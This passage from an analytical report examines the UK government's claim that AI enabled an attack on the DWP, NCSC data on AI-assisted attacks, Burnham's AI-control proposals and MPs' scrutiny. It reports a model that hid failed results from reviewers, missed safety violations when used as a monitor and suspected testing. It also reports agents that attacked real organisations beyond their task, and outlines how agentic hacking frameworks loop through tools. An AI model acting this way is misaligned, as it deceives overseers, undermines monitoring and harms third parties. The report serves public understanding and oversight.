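| 10% | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| 2% | 320 | 12 | 96% |

The agents behave the same way in all three rows. If half of the attacks without AI are just as fast, because scripts are common, speed raises the chance that AI was used only from 40 to 52 per cent, so the investigator learns very little. If only 2 per cent are as fast, the investigator can be almost certain that AI was used. Slammer and NotPetya show that attacks without AI can be extremely fast, but not how often they are. To estimate that, an investigator would have to compare this attack with many past ones, measured in the same way. The NCSC may have the records for this comparison, but Burnham did not refer to any.

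The chance that a fast attack was the work of an agent also depends on the share of all attacks that agents carry out. If agents had been behind only 100 of the 1,000 attacks, 80 of those would be fast, and so would 90 of the 900 attacks without AI, or 10 per cent. The chance would then be 80 in 170, or 47 per cent, down from 84 per cent.

A second sign can make up for weak evidence from speed. In the top row, 320 fast attacks are by agents and 300 are without AI, so the chance that a fast attack is by an agent is 52 per cent. If investigators also see the intruder adapting quickly to unexpected errors in half of the fast attacks by agents and in 5 per cent of the others, then 160 attacks by agents and 15 without AI show both signs, and the chance rises to 91 per cent. If Burnham meant this kind of thing by "nature", his evidence may have been quite good.

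However, the second sign has to add new evidence. Suppose officials noticed that the intruder was fast and also approached many systems at once. Any automated tool does both, so treating these as two separate signs of AI would count automation twice.

The result also depends on what "AI-enabled" means. In the top row, suppose someone had used a chatbot a little in 500 of the 600 other attacks, perhaps to write an email, and half of those 500 were fast for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Then 570 of the 620 fast attacks would have involved AI in some way: 320 by agents and 250 with a little help from a chatbot. The chance that a fast attack was "AI-enabled" in this broad sense would be 92 per cent, up from 90 per cent before anyone looked at its speed. The chance that an agent did most of the work would still be only 52 per cent.

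## Are AI-assisted attacks rising, and what weaknesses do they use?

Burnham told the Liaison Committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. According to the transcript, he said this statistic "does relate to the DWP" and that the reports came from both the public and the private sector.

### How large a rise?

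If November's count exceeded the total for the previous six months, May to October, it was more than six times their monthly average and over half of all reports in the seven months. It was not necessarily six times October's count. The numbers in this table are invented, and every row is consistent with Burnham's statement.

| Pattern | May | June | July | Aug | Sept | Oct | Six-month total | Nov |
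|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, then a jump | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 61 |
| Doubling every month | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 63 | 64 |
| Very small numbers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If the count had doubled every month, November's would be only twice October's. The NCSC says the rise it reports began in September, so a build-up over the autumn seems more likely than a sudden jump in November. When the numbers are very small, a single attacker who tried five organisations in one week could account for the whole month's count.

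### The missing data

The NCSC does not appear to have published the counts. Its main public account of the trend is a blog post from 24 November, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Press reports on the post quote "a marked rise" but give no number.

The agency does publish yearly totals for the incidents it handles. Quinn's *UK Facing 4 Major Cyber-Attacks Each Week, Warns NCSC* gives 429 for the twelve months to August 2025, of which 204 were "nationally significant", up from 89 a year earlier. Yet requests for the agency's help stayed level over the same period, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*. AI-assisted attacks could multiply without changing the total if criminals who would have broken in anyway switched to AI tools. Burnham said that cyber-attacks as a whole were also increasing, but gave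 no figure.

Sources can disagree even about figures that officials announce publicly. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in a lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, that the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* gives the period as the year to May 2026. Computer Weekly gives it as January to May, which would make the monthly rate more than twice as high.

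Burnham did not define "AI-assisted" either, and Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows how much the definition can matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of the accounts (about 560) used AI to write malware, while 6.5 per cent (54) used it to help them move around inside a network they had already broken into. These figures count accounts rather than attacks, but anyone counting AI-assisted attacks also has to choose between a broader and a narrower definition.

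It is also unclear how the NCSC checks what victims tell it. Proving that an attacker used AI "remains operationally difficult", according to *AI Security 2026* (2026), a report from the British security company Sophos. In one unusual case, Sophos had good evidence because the development framework was still on a device it could examine. In many other cases, the data recorded by security software contains no trace of AI, so Sophos thinks there are more AI-assisted attacks than any security company can prove. Overcounting is also likely, since victims may blame AI for the work of an ordinary script.

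Victims may have become more likely to suspect AI and report it. Horne's warning about AI made the news on 3 November, and the NCSC's post three weeks later named the tools that attackers were using. That post can explain only a little of the November figure, because only six days of the month remained. A change inside the NCSC could matter more. If its staff began routinely asking about AI in September, they would have missed some cases from May to August, making the later months look worse by comparison.

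The figure may also count one attacker many times. A person with an AI agent can try to break into hundreds of organisations with little effort, and if 50 of them report it, the NCSC could record one campaign or 50 attacks.

These gaps leave the size of the rise very uncertain, but AI-assisted attacks probably did rise. The NCSC's post draws on people who see the cases, as its three authors include an incident handler and a data scientist. In *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026), the agency's chief technology officer wrote on 28 November that "agentic activity is driving the tempo" of that week's operations. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents.

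On 22 September Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. He reported much the same on 3 November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). It is a little odd, then, that three weeks later the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Analysts may have noticed the pattern only when they looked back over several months of cases. It is also possible that AI-assisted attacks rose while attacks in general did not, or did not rise as much as discoveries of new flaws.

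### Familiar weaknesses

The NCSC attributes the rise largely to "agentic offensive frameworks". Developers originally built this software so that security teams could test their own organisations' defences. It connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools and lets the model run them in a loop:

1. The model plans a series of steps against a target.
2. It runs a tool, such as a scanner.
3. It reads the result, including any error message.
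4. It decides what to try next.

Artex was the framework receiving the most attention in late November, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It had reportedly been used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Attackers can run such frameworks with free downloadable models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

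A framework can go from finding a flaw to exploiting it in minutes, and it tries every password and entry point it finds. In the incidents the NCSC describes, attackers made automated attempts on organisations' internet-facing services "in quick succession". Some services went down. In other cases, the attackers gained a foothold, and an agent or a person then moved further into the network.

Yet the agency wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. Faisal lists the weaknesses involved:

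- passwords and access keys that programmers have accidentally left in stored code
- mistakes in the files that set up an organisation's servers
- systems that still have their factory password or ask for none
- poorly protected APIs, the connections through which programs exchange data

People can find these weaknesses without AI, but it takes time. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI agent can now find in minutes. Removing the key prevents both people and agents from using it, which is why the NCSC said that good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

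The frameworks also send a great deal of traffic and touch almost everything they find, so defenders can spot them fairly easily, though the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. This probably affects the November figure too, because victims are more likely to notice and report a noisy agent than an attacker who asked a chatbot for advice.

The NCSC's reassurance about old weaknesses may not hold for long, because the attacks it describes mostly used cheap or second-hand models. A week later, the AI Security Institute announced that OpenAI's newest models had broken into a simulated network with no planted flaws. The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet, as quoted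 in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

### From the national trend to the DWP

Without other evidence, the chance that any one attack involved AI depends on the share of all attacks that are AI-assisted, which can't be worked out from Burnham's statistic about the national rise. Suppose the NCSC handled 36 incidents in November, about its monthly average in the year to August 2025. If AI-assisted attacks had risen from one a month to seven, they would make up 19 per cent of the total, and if they had risen from four to 25, they would make up 69 per cent. Both cases fit what Burnham said, but a November attack picked at random would probably not have involved AI in the first case and probably would have in the second.

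Burnham's reasoning may also be partly circular. The DWP reported its attack to the NCSC in November, so his figure probably includes it if officials had already classed it as AI-assisted. He would then be using the DWP case as part of the evidence for his claim about that same case, which would matter if the NCSC had counted only five attacks but hardly at all if it had counted hundreds.

The description of the frameworks may be more useful than the total. If the DWP's records showed the same rapid retries, exhaustive search for entry points and traces of tools that the NCSC had seen elsewhere since September, that would be good evidence that an AI agent was involved. But Burnham did not compare the DWP attack with the others, and neither did the NCSC in that post, which it published two days before the DWP detected the attack.

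### Horne's warning

Before the DWP attack, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review on 3 November, Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months. He said this was because attackers could now find and exploit, on a huge scale, flaws that organisations had tolerated for far too long, not because AI had "invented new ways to attack us".

In the review, the NCSC also judged it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. On the intelligence analysts' scale, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 per cent. Ransomware locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The agency also expected China and Russia to be using AI routinely in their cyber operations by 2028.

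ABC News and the agency's own press release both broadened the forecast. ABC News reported that the country would "likely" face AI cyber-attacks on its infrastructure, with ransomware as one example. The headline of the press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), left out the probability and described the UK as "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The government counts its own services as critical infrastructure, but Burnham did not describe the DWP attack as ransomware, so the attack does not confirm the original forecast.

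In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. The wave of attacks it described in November 2026 looks much like this, although many relied on exposed passwords and faulty settings, which a software update would not fix.

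### The government's own defences

The British government has many old weaknesses for attackers to find. In 2022 it set a target for the whole public sector to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and methods of attack by 2030. When it launched the Government Cyber Action Plan in January 2026, it admitted that it could not meet the target and that its approach to its own cyber security had failed, as Martin reported.

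*Government Cyber Action Plan* (UK Parliament, 2026), the ministerial statement that introduced the plan, described the harm done by earlier attacks. In one, attackers stole data from the Legal Aid Agency. Another hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other laboratory services for the NHS, delaying more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributing to a patient's death. Neither the minister's account of these attacks nor the plan's admission about 2030 depended on AI.

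The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending for Parliament, had described the problem a year earlier in *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025). Independent assessors examined 58 critical IT systems in 2024 and found significant gaps in their defences. Departments were also running at least 228 legacy systems (old technology that is hard to update or secure), and the government did not know how vulnerable they were. One in three cyber security jobs was vacant or filled by a temporary worker.

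The NAO's count of legacy systems dates from March 2024, more than two and a half years before the DWP attack, and departments may have replaced some of them since. But more recent evidence also points to serious weaknesses. In a trial called Project DROMOS, officials used advanced AI models to look for flaws in the government's own networks. According to Martin's report on the annual review, they found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities" in live systems. Some of these potential issues may have turned out to be harmless, and the published figure doesn't include the number of systems tested. The trial may also have made those networks safer, since officials can repair the flaws they find before an attacker uses them.

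### The DWP's systems and the way in

The NAO reported its findings for government as a whole, and less is public about the DWP in particular. The best-known criticism of the department's technology concerns the State Pension. In January 2022 the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, blamed outdated systems and heavy reliance on manual work for errors that had left an estimated 134,000 pensioners underpaid. This is good evidence that the DWP was using old technology at the time, but it doesn't show that the systems were easy to break into.

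The outage doesn't show where the weakness was, because it affected both the State Pension system and the much newer Universal Credit system, and the DWP had taken services offline as a precaution.

Neither the DWP nor Burnham has disclosed how the attackers got in. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) still listed the route as unknown on 1 December. They might have found a forgotten access key, exploited an old system that no longer receives fixes, or come in through a supplier. If an AI agent found a key left in the department's code, the attack would be AI-enabled, but a routine check could have prevented it. If the agent discovered an unknown flaw, the DWP would have had no fix to install, and its best defence would have been to notice the intruder quickly.

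## What did Burnham use the attack to argue for?

On 30 November, Burnham made proposals to strengthen Britain's defences against cyber-attacks and to keep advanced AI under human control through an agreement between governments. The attack on the DWP is a good reason to strengthen defences, although much of that work was already under way. It adds little to the case for an agreement on AI, which depends mainly on evidence about how AI companies build their models.

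In its release, the Prime Minister's Office cited the attack as a reason to "keep people safe at home" through better cyber defences, and largely kept it separate from Burnham's proposals for controlling AI. But in the committee hearing, Byrne asked about both in a single question. According to the Liaison Committee transcript, Burnham replied by reading from a letter about the pace of AI development. He then gave the NCSC's figure on AI-assisted attacks, linked it to the DWP, and concluded, "So something is changing." He made his proposals for controlling AI shortly afterwards, so a listener could easily have taken the attack as evidence for them.

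### Cyber defence

| Measure | What it would do | Status on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent investigation | Find the cause of the DWP incident | Ordered after the attack |
| Expert-led DWP review | Make the DWP's services more resilient and find lessons for other departments | Requested after the attack |
| Cabinet Secretary's review | Examine all departments' cyber defences | Requested after the attack |
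| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Tighten the rules for essential services and some of their suppliers | Already before Parliament |
| Amendment to the Bill | Commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should cover its own services | Announced, not yet tabled |
| Another £500 million | Pay for AI testing, AI-powered defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Already in the Budget |
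| National Cyber Action Plan | Improve the defences of businesses and the public | Due on 9 December |

The investigation could show how the attackers got in and whether Burnham was right that AI enabled the attack. When he announced it, he did not say who would run it, when it would finish or whether he would publish the findings.

The DWP will organise its own review at Burnham's request. "Expert-led" suggests that outsiders will do the work, but DWP officials may choose the experts and decide what they look at. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, will commission the review of every other department. Since auditors had already described serious gaps in the government's defences, a rapid review may mostly confirm known problems. It would be more useful if the reviewers decided which old systems to repair first and who would pay.

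Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, a year before the attack. It would toughen security rules for services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. All of these would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and face larger fines for breaking the rules.

As the Bill stood, the DWP's own services were outside those rules. The planned amendment would only commit ministers to a review, after which they could leave the rules unchanged. The Bill might help against an attack like this one if it came through an IT supplier. Even if the rules did cover departments, the fines would matter less than the minimum standards, because a fined department would pay with public money.

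The £500 million is on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Replacing departments' old technology is not among the three uses listed in the release, which does not specify how much each use will get or how many years the £500 million covers.

The National Cyber Action Plan is easily confused with the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026, which deals with the government's own systems. Downing Street promised that the new plan would be a "generational upgrade" for the country but gave no details. Officials had almost certainly written most of it before the attack, which came 13 days before the publication date.

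The thinking behind these measures also predates the attack. In April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers to business leaders, warned that new AI models could do hacking work that "previously required rare expertise". One piece of advice did follow the attack. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had suggested people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". That could help someone whose bank went offline, but not a claimant who could not reach the DWP.

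### The AI Security Institute's letter

Burnham read from a four-page letter by the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It is dated Sunday 29 November, and the government published it on Monday afternoon at Burnham's request. Constantin reported that the directors wrote it on Saturday, but Burnham told the committee that it "came in yesterday", which fits the Sunday date.

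De Zoete and Burnikell argued that AI companies are using AI to build their next models, and that this is speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether it would reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives two of the figures behind the argument. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding company shares.

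Both figures suggest a rapid change, but neither shows that people have left the process. Constantin noted that a human was watching the work that Anthropic's models led. The 26 per cent also depends on what the company counts as leading research. OpenAI's figure measures how much its agents were used, not how much they discovered, and an agent can use a lot of computing time on ideas that fail.

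De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. They argued that if AI did more of the research while people became less able to monitor it, AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to oversee and control it.

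The institute's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra give some support to this worry. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the institute had it check transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19 per cent of cases, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. This matters because companies cannot review everything their agents do and increasingly need AI to help check it. In 85 per cent of runs, the model also suspected it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

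De Zoete and Burnikell introduced their main conclusion with the words "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They wrote that AI "could" outpace control, and the published extracts give no probability or date. This modest claim would still justify preparation if the possible harm were large enough. They also had a reason not to wait for clear evidence of a sharp acceleration, which they warned "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted by Self, 2026, in *Burnham*).

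This is a reasonable argument for acting early, because designing safety checks and getting countries to agree on them takes time. But it can also justify almost any measure, since a lack of clear evidence no longer counts against the measure. It is a better argument for small steps that would produce evidence, such as requiring companies to report how much research their AI does, than for burdensome restrictions.

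The institute's research on cyber-attacks comes closest to the events at the DWP. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Length here usually means the time a skilled person would need. If AI could complete a one-hour task, then a year later it could complete one of nearly three hours at the older rate, or more than five hours with a doubling time of five months.

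### The "tipping point"

Burnham read out the institute's doubts along with its conclusion, but his own comments were stronger. After quoting the passage that called recursive self-improvement "highly uncertain", he added that the prospect appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributed those words to the letter. In the transcript, they come after the quotation, as part of Burnham's own explanation.

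He also used "tipping point" in two ways. In Downing Street's release, the tipping point is the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction, and the world is "approaching" it. Before the committee, as Constantin quoted him, he said "we're at the tipping point" where AI could become a technology "that creates significant harm". The second version is more urgent and much broader. A criminal who uses AI to shut down a benefits system causes significant harm whether or not AI can improve itself. The broader meaning can therefore make the DWP attack look like an example of the tipping point, though it isn't one under the release's definition.

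### Four principles and a compact

Burnham offered four principles, which his office called "guardrails", as the start of an international discussion:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the companies.
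- **AI for good:** developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would do harm with it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The United States will hand over the presidency at a meeting in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December 2026. The AI Security Institute will publish proposals for international standards before that meeting, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. The leaders' summit in Manchester is not until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act.

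The plan was well advanced before the attack on the DWP, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it, though it may have brought the subject more attention. Burnham said in September that AI would be at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. On 22 September he promised the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would work towards standards for the most capable systems, and in October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how the institute would help.

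The institute also wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hoped that agreed good practice could later inform formal standards. Burnham took a similar approach in his announcement, asking companies to be transparent and offering to evaluate their models. G20 declarations are not legally binding either, so the compact would probably depend on each country passing its own laws or persuading its own companies.

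Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board. That would be difficult, but it is hard to see how the compact could work without them, since most of the leading AI companies are in those two countries. A British rule requiring AI labs to let inspectors in would have little effect on a lab in California or Beijing. Both countries joined a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, but it did not commit them to outside inspections, and a compact that did would be much harder to agree.

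At home, Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who can take decisions for the whole government. This one's remit covers AI's benefits as well as its safety, and it could settle disputes between a department that wants to use AI quickly and one worried about its risks.

### What the companies told him

On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sir Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in the following days. Downing Street did not publish their answers.

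Byrne (2026) published a transcript of his exchange with the Prime Minister in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham said that "some in that world" thought intervention was needed and that "even they are becoming worried", but he did not say which of them had told him this.

Their concern deserves some weight because the companies see their most advanced models before anyone else does. They also have their own interests. A company that expects rules anyway may prefer to help write them, and large companies can afford inspections that would burden smaller rivals. A private warning is also hard for outsiders to assess.

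The companies' cooperation with the institute has been uneven. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute access to new models. OpenAI evidently did provide access, because the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But voluntary verification has a serious weakness, because a company can refuse a test when it would be most inconvenient.

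### Would the principles have helped the DWP?

The fourth principle is the most obviously relevant to an attack like this one, because attackers who cannot obtain a capable model cannot use it against the DWP. Burnham told the committee that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors". This is difficult because the attackers the NCSC described were already using downloaded models and resold access. An international agreement could restrict only future releases. Restrictions could also keep useful tools from defenders, including officials looking for flaws in government networks.

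Transparency could help after an attack. If a company quickly reported that someone was using its model against a government department, the department might get a warning, and investigators would have much better evidence than the speed of the activity. Whether companies would report such attacks depends on whether "incidents" includes crimes by users or only failures by the AI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had already raised reporting in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a letter published by UK Parliament, she asked whether the reporting requirements were adequate and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

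Independent verification would help less directly. Outside experts could test whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping with an attack, and press the company to fix any weaknesses before release. They could do little about someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards.

Control is the hardest principle to apply because it depends on whose wishes the AI should follow. An AI that helps a criminal break into the DWP is under perfect control if "what we want" means what the user wants, but it has failed if the phrase means what the developer and the public want, because it should have refused.

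To remove a forgotten password from its code, the DWP would need the kind of work in Burnham's first set of proposals; none of the four principles would remove it.

### Misuse and loss of control

The difficulty with the first principle reflects a wider difference between misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In loss of control, the AI does something its developers and users do not want, and they may be unable to stop it. Ministers described the DWP attack as deliberate and malicious, which fits misuse.

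If the investigation finds that nobody used AI against the DWP, the institute's argument would be just as strong, because the figures on AI-led research and the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra do not depend on the attack. If it finds that a criminal gave an AI agent the department's name and the agent did everything else, that would be important evidence that AI can carry out serious attacks in the real world, and would support the institute's findings on cyber tasks. But it would provide almost no evidence about whether AI can build better AI, or whether people could control the result.

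The two dangers also need different remedies. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted companies might reduce misuse, but recursive self-improvement would most likely begin at those companies. Better passwords and faster software updates could stop many criminals, but would not help a company notice that its own AI was hiding failed results from reviewers.

There is still a good case for discussing the two dangers together. Both arise partly because developers can't reliably make models follow their rules. Criminals exploit this weakness by getting a model to do something its developer has forbidden, but a model can also fail to follow its instructions when no criminal is involved. Research that made models follow these rules more reliably could therefore reduce both dangers.

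An AI that gets out of control may also behave much like a hacker. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a case from its own laboratory in July 2026. The institute ran agents on a cyber security challenge 122 times, using several models. In ten runs, about 8 per cent, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

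The organisations targeted in those runs faced activity that no person had asked for. They might have struggled to tell it from a criminal's attack, and the same defences would have helped, including disconnecting systems as the DWP did. Burnham's first set of proposals could therefore offer some protection against loss of control as well as misuse.

However, the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and turned off some safety filters for its tests. The agents' task already involved hacking, and they went beyond its limits. This is good evidence that agents can overstep their instructions, but what they did falls far short of designing their own successors and escaping human control altogether.

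Linking the DWP attack to the warning about advanced AI also carries a political risk. If the investigation finds that AI played only a small part in the attack, people may dismiss the warning too, even though it was based on other evidence. Burnham could have reduced that risk by telling the committee that the letter's argument did not depend on the attack.

The investigation could still find evidence directly relevant to loss of control. Even if the attack was deliberate and malicious, any records recovered from an AI agent might show that the agent did things its operators had not intended, such as breaking into systems they had told it to avoid.

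## How did MPs respond?

In the opening exchanges of the Liaison Committee session, neither Hillier nor Byrne asked Burnham what the AI had done or how the government knew about it. By the next day, three opposition MPs had sent the DWP written questions about cost, missed payments and self-employed claimants. These five MPs had other priorities, but that doesn't mean they believed the AI claim.

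### In the committee room

According to the Liaison Committee transcript, Hillier asked Burnham about the attack on the DWP before the session's planned themes. After two questions, she invited Byrne to ask a brief follow-up.

She was also asking before the government had given MPs a full account. Burnham expected McFadden to make his statement to the Commons while the committee was still sitting, so the chairs had to question the Prime Minister without it.

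The format of the session may explain the MPs' response more than party loyalty does. Hillier and Byrne are Labour MPs, like Burnham, and Hillier warmly welcomed him as the first Prime Minister from Labour and its sister party, the Co-operative Party, but select committee chairs often press ministers from their own side. Disability News Service's *Burnham avoids questions on Timms and Milburn reports* (2026) reports that 12 chairs shared 97 minutes and asked 71 questions. That is about eight minutes for each chair, and less than a minute and a half for each question and its answer. The subjects ranged from Russian oil to Heathrow. The news agency's list of more than 20 topics includes the hacking of the DWP and AI, but it does not show whether anyone returned to the evidence for the AI claim later in the session.

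Debbie Abrahams, the Labour chair of the Work and Pensions Committee, which scrutinises the DWP, did not take part. She was at the Commons that afternoon but had not asked for a slot. Disability News Service criticised her for this because it wanted her to question Burnham about two reviews of support for disabled people. She has not explained her decision, and it is not evidence of her view of the attack. Her absence meant that Burnham was not questioned by the chair with the most reason to know how the department's systems work and what happens to claimants when they fail.

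Disability News Service also reported that nobody mentioned disabled people during the session, though Hillier's question about claimants covered them in principle. Burnham advised everyone "not to worry", but people trying to claim PIP or Attendance Allowance had more reason to worry than most because the DWP cannot backdate those benefits. A follow-up question about them might have produced a more useful answer.

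### Byrne and the AI companies

In his first question, Byrne raised the use of AI by criminals and hostile states, and by companies to improve AI "without humans in the loop". He asked how Burnham would strengthen the country's defences against both dangers. He treated AI-enabled attacks as a real threat but did not mention the DWP, so he neither supported nor challenged what Burnham had just said about it.

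Byrne was interested in AI safety before the attack. In his post about the exchange, he linked to a report on the subject that his committee had published a fortnight earlier, and wrote that it had set out many of the principles Burnham announced. He told Burnham that the principles were "really good to hear".

He was less satisfied with the AI companies. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the leading AI companies would accept Burnham's principles. Burnham replied that he was not offering "off-the-cuff comments" and cited his recent talks with the companies.

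This was a good test of the transparency principle, because a company can agree that governments and the public should know about the risks and still redact the passages that would inform them. Some redactions are reasonable, such as those that stop people getting around a safeguard, but outsiders who cannot read the redacted passages have to trust the company's reasons for removing them. Byrne did not make the comparison in his question, but MPs faced much the same problem with the DWP attack, since ministers had given them a conclusion about AI and withheld most of the evidence.

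Burnham credited Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, with establishing the AI Security Institute while Prime Minister, and called the institute "a global asset". That may make it easier for Conservatives to support the policy, but it is not evidence of what they thought of his claim about the DWP.

### McFadden's statement

Constantin reported that McFadden would not name an attacker and told the Commons that the government believed AI tools had enabled the attack. MPs in the committee room had instead heard Burnham "confirm" it the same afternoon.

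Two days earlier, on Saturday, McFadden had said much less, telling reporters, "I can't say more at this stage about what caused it," Inquisitr reported. An obvious question on Monday was what had changed since then.

Burnham's evidence was the activity that officials saw when they discovered the attack, so they presumably had at least some of it by Saturday. They may have needed the weekend to analyse it, in which case the claim rests on several days' work. Or they may have suspected AI from the start and waited until Monday for permission to say so, in which case the claim may be little more than a first impression.

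McFadden may instead have used "what caused it" to mean how the attackers got in, which was still unknown on Monday. If so, his two statements were about different things, and the government's view of AI's role may not have changed.

After a ministerial statement, the main opposition party's spokesperson normally replies first, and other MPs then ask questions. Press accounts of this statement concentrated on McFadden and give little information about how the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats or the smaller parties replied. The lack of coverage doesn't show that those parties agreed or were indifferent.

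Parliament could still examine the evidence despite McFadden's concern that too much detail could help attackers. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, takes classified evidence in private and oversees GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. The law limits what the committee can examine while an operation is under way, but it could eventually ask who made the assessment and how confident they were, then publish its conclusions without the technical details. The Work and Pensions Committee could question McFadden and his officials in public about the department's preparations and its treatment of claimants.

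### Written questions

MPs can also question a department in writing. For a "named day" question, the MP chooses the date by which the minister must reply, but a minister who isn't ready can send a holding answer.

Andrew Snowden, the Conservative MP for Fylde, tabled a question on the day of Burnham's testimony asking for an estimate of the incident's total cost to the DWP. In the reply, published by UK Parliament on 3 December, Greenwood wrote that the department had not made an estimate.

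That was unsurprising, because some services were still offline and the largest costs of an attack often come later, when an organisation rebuilds its systems. After ransomware disabled its computers in February 2020, Redcar and Cleveland council, in north-east England, put the cost at more than £10 million. The DWP is vastly larger, but its costs need not be proportionally larger, because it shut down many of its systems as a precaution and may have to repair only a few.

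A useful estimate would also have to separate new spending, such as overtime, outside specialists and repairs, from money the department would have paid anyway, such as Universal Credit backdated because the website wasn't working. The cost of the 600 civil servants who moved to the phone lines is harder to classify, since the government was already paying them but their usual work had to wait. Greenwood did not say whether the department would produce an estimate later, so Snowden or another MP would need to ask again.

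The Liberal Democrat Steve Darling and Plaid Cymru's Ann Davies asked the other two questions, which were about claimants. Davies first received a holding answer, which the DWP replaced on 7 December.

The full answer, published by UK Parliament, does not include the number of self-employed claimants who had to report their earnings in person or by phone, or the number who were paid late. The department wrote that its aim in collecting the information was "to ensure their payments were processed as usual". Darling requested daily figures for missed payments, which would have helped to show whether the department had succeeded, but did not get them.

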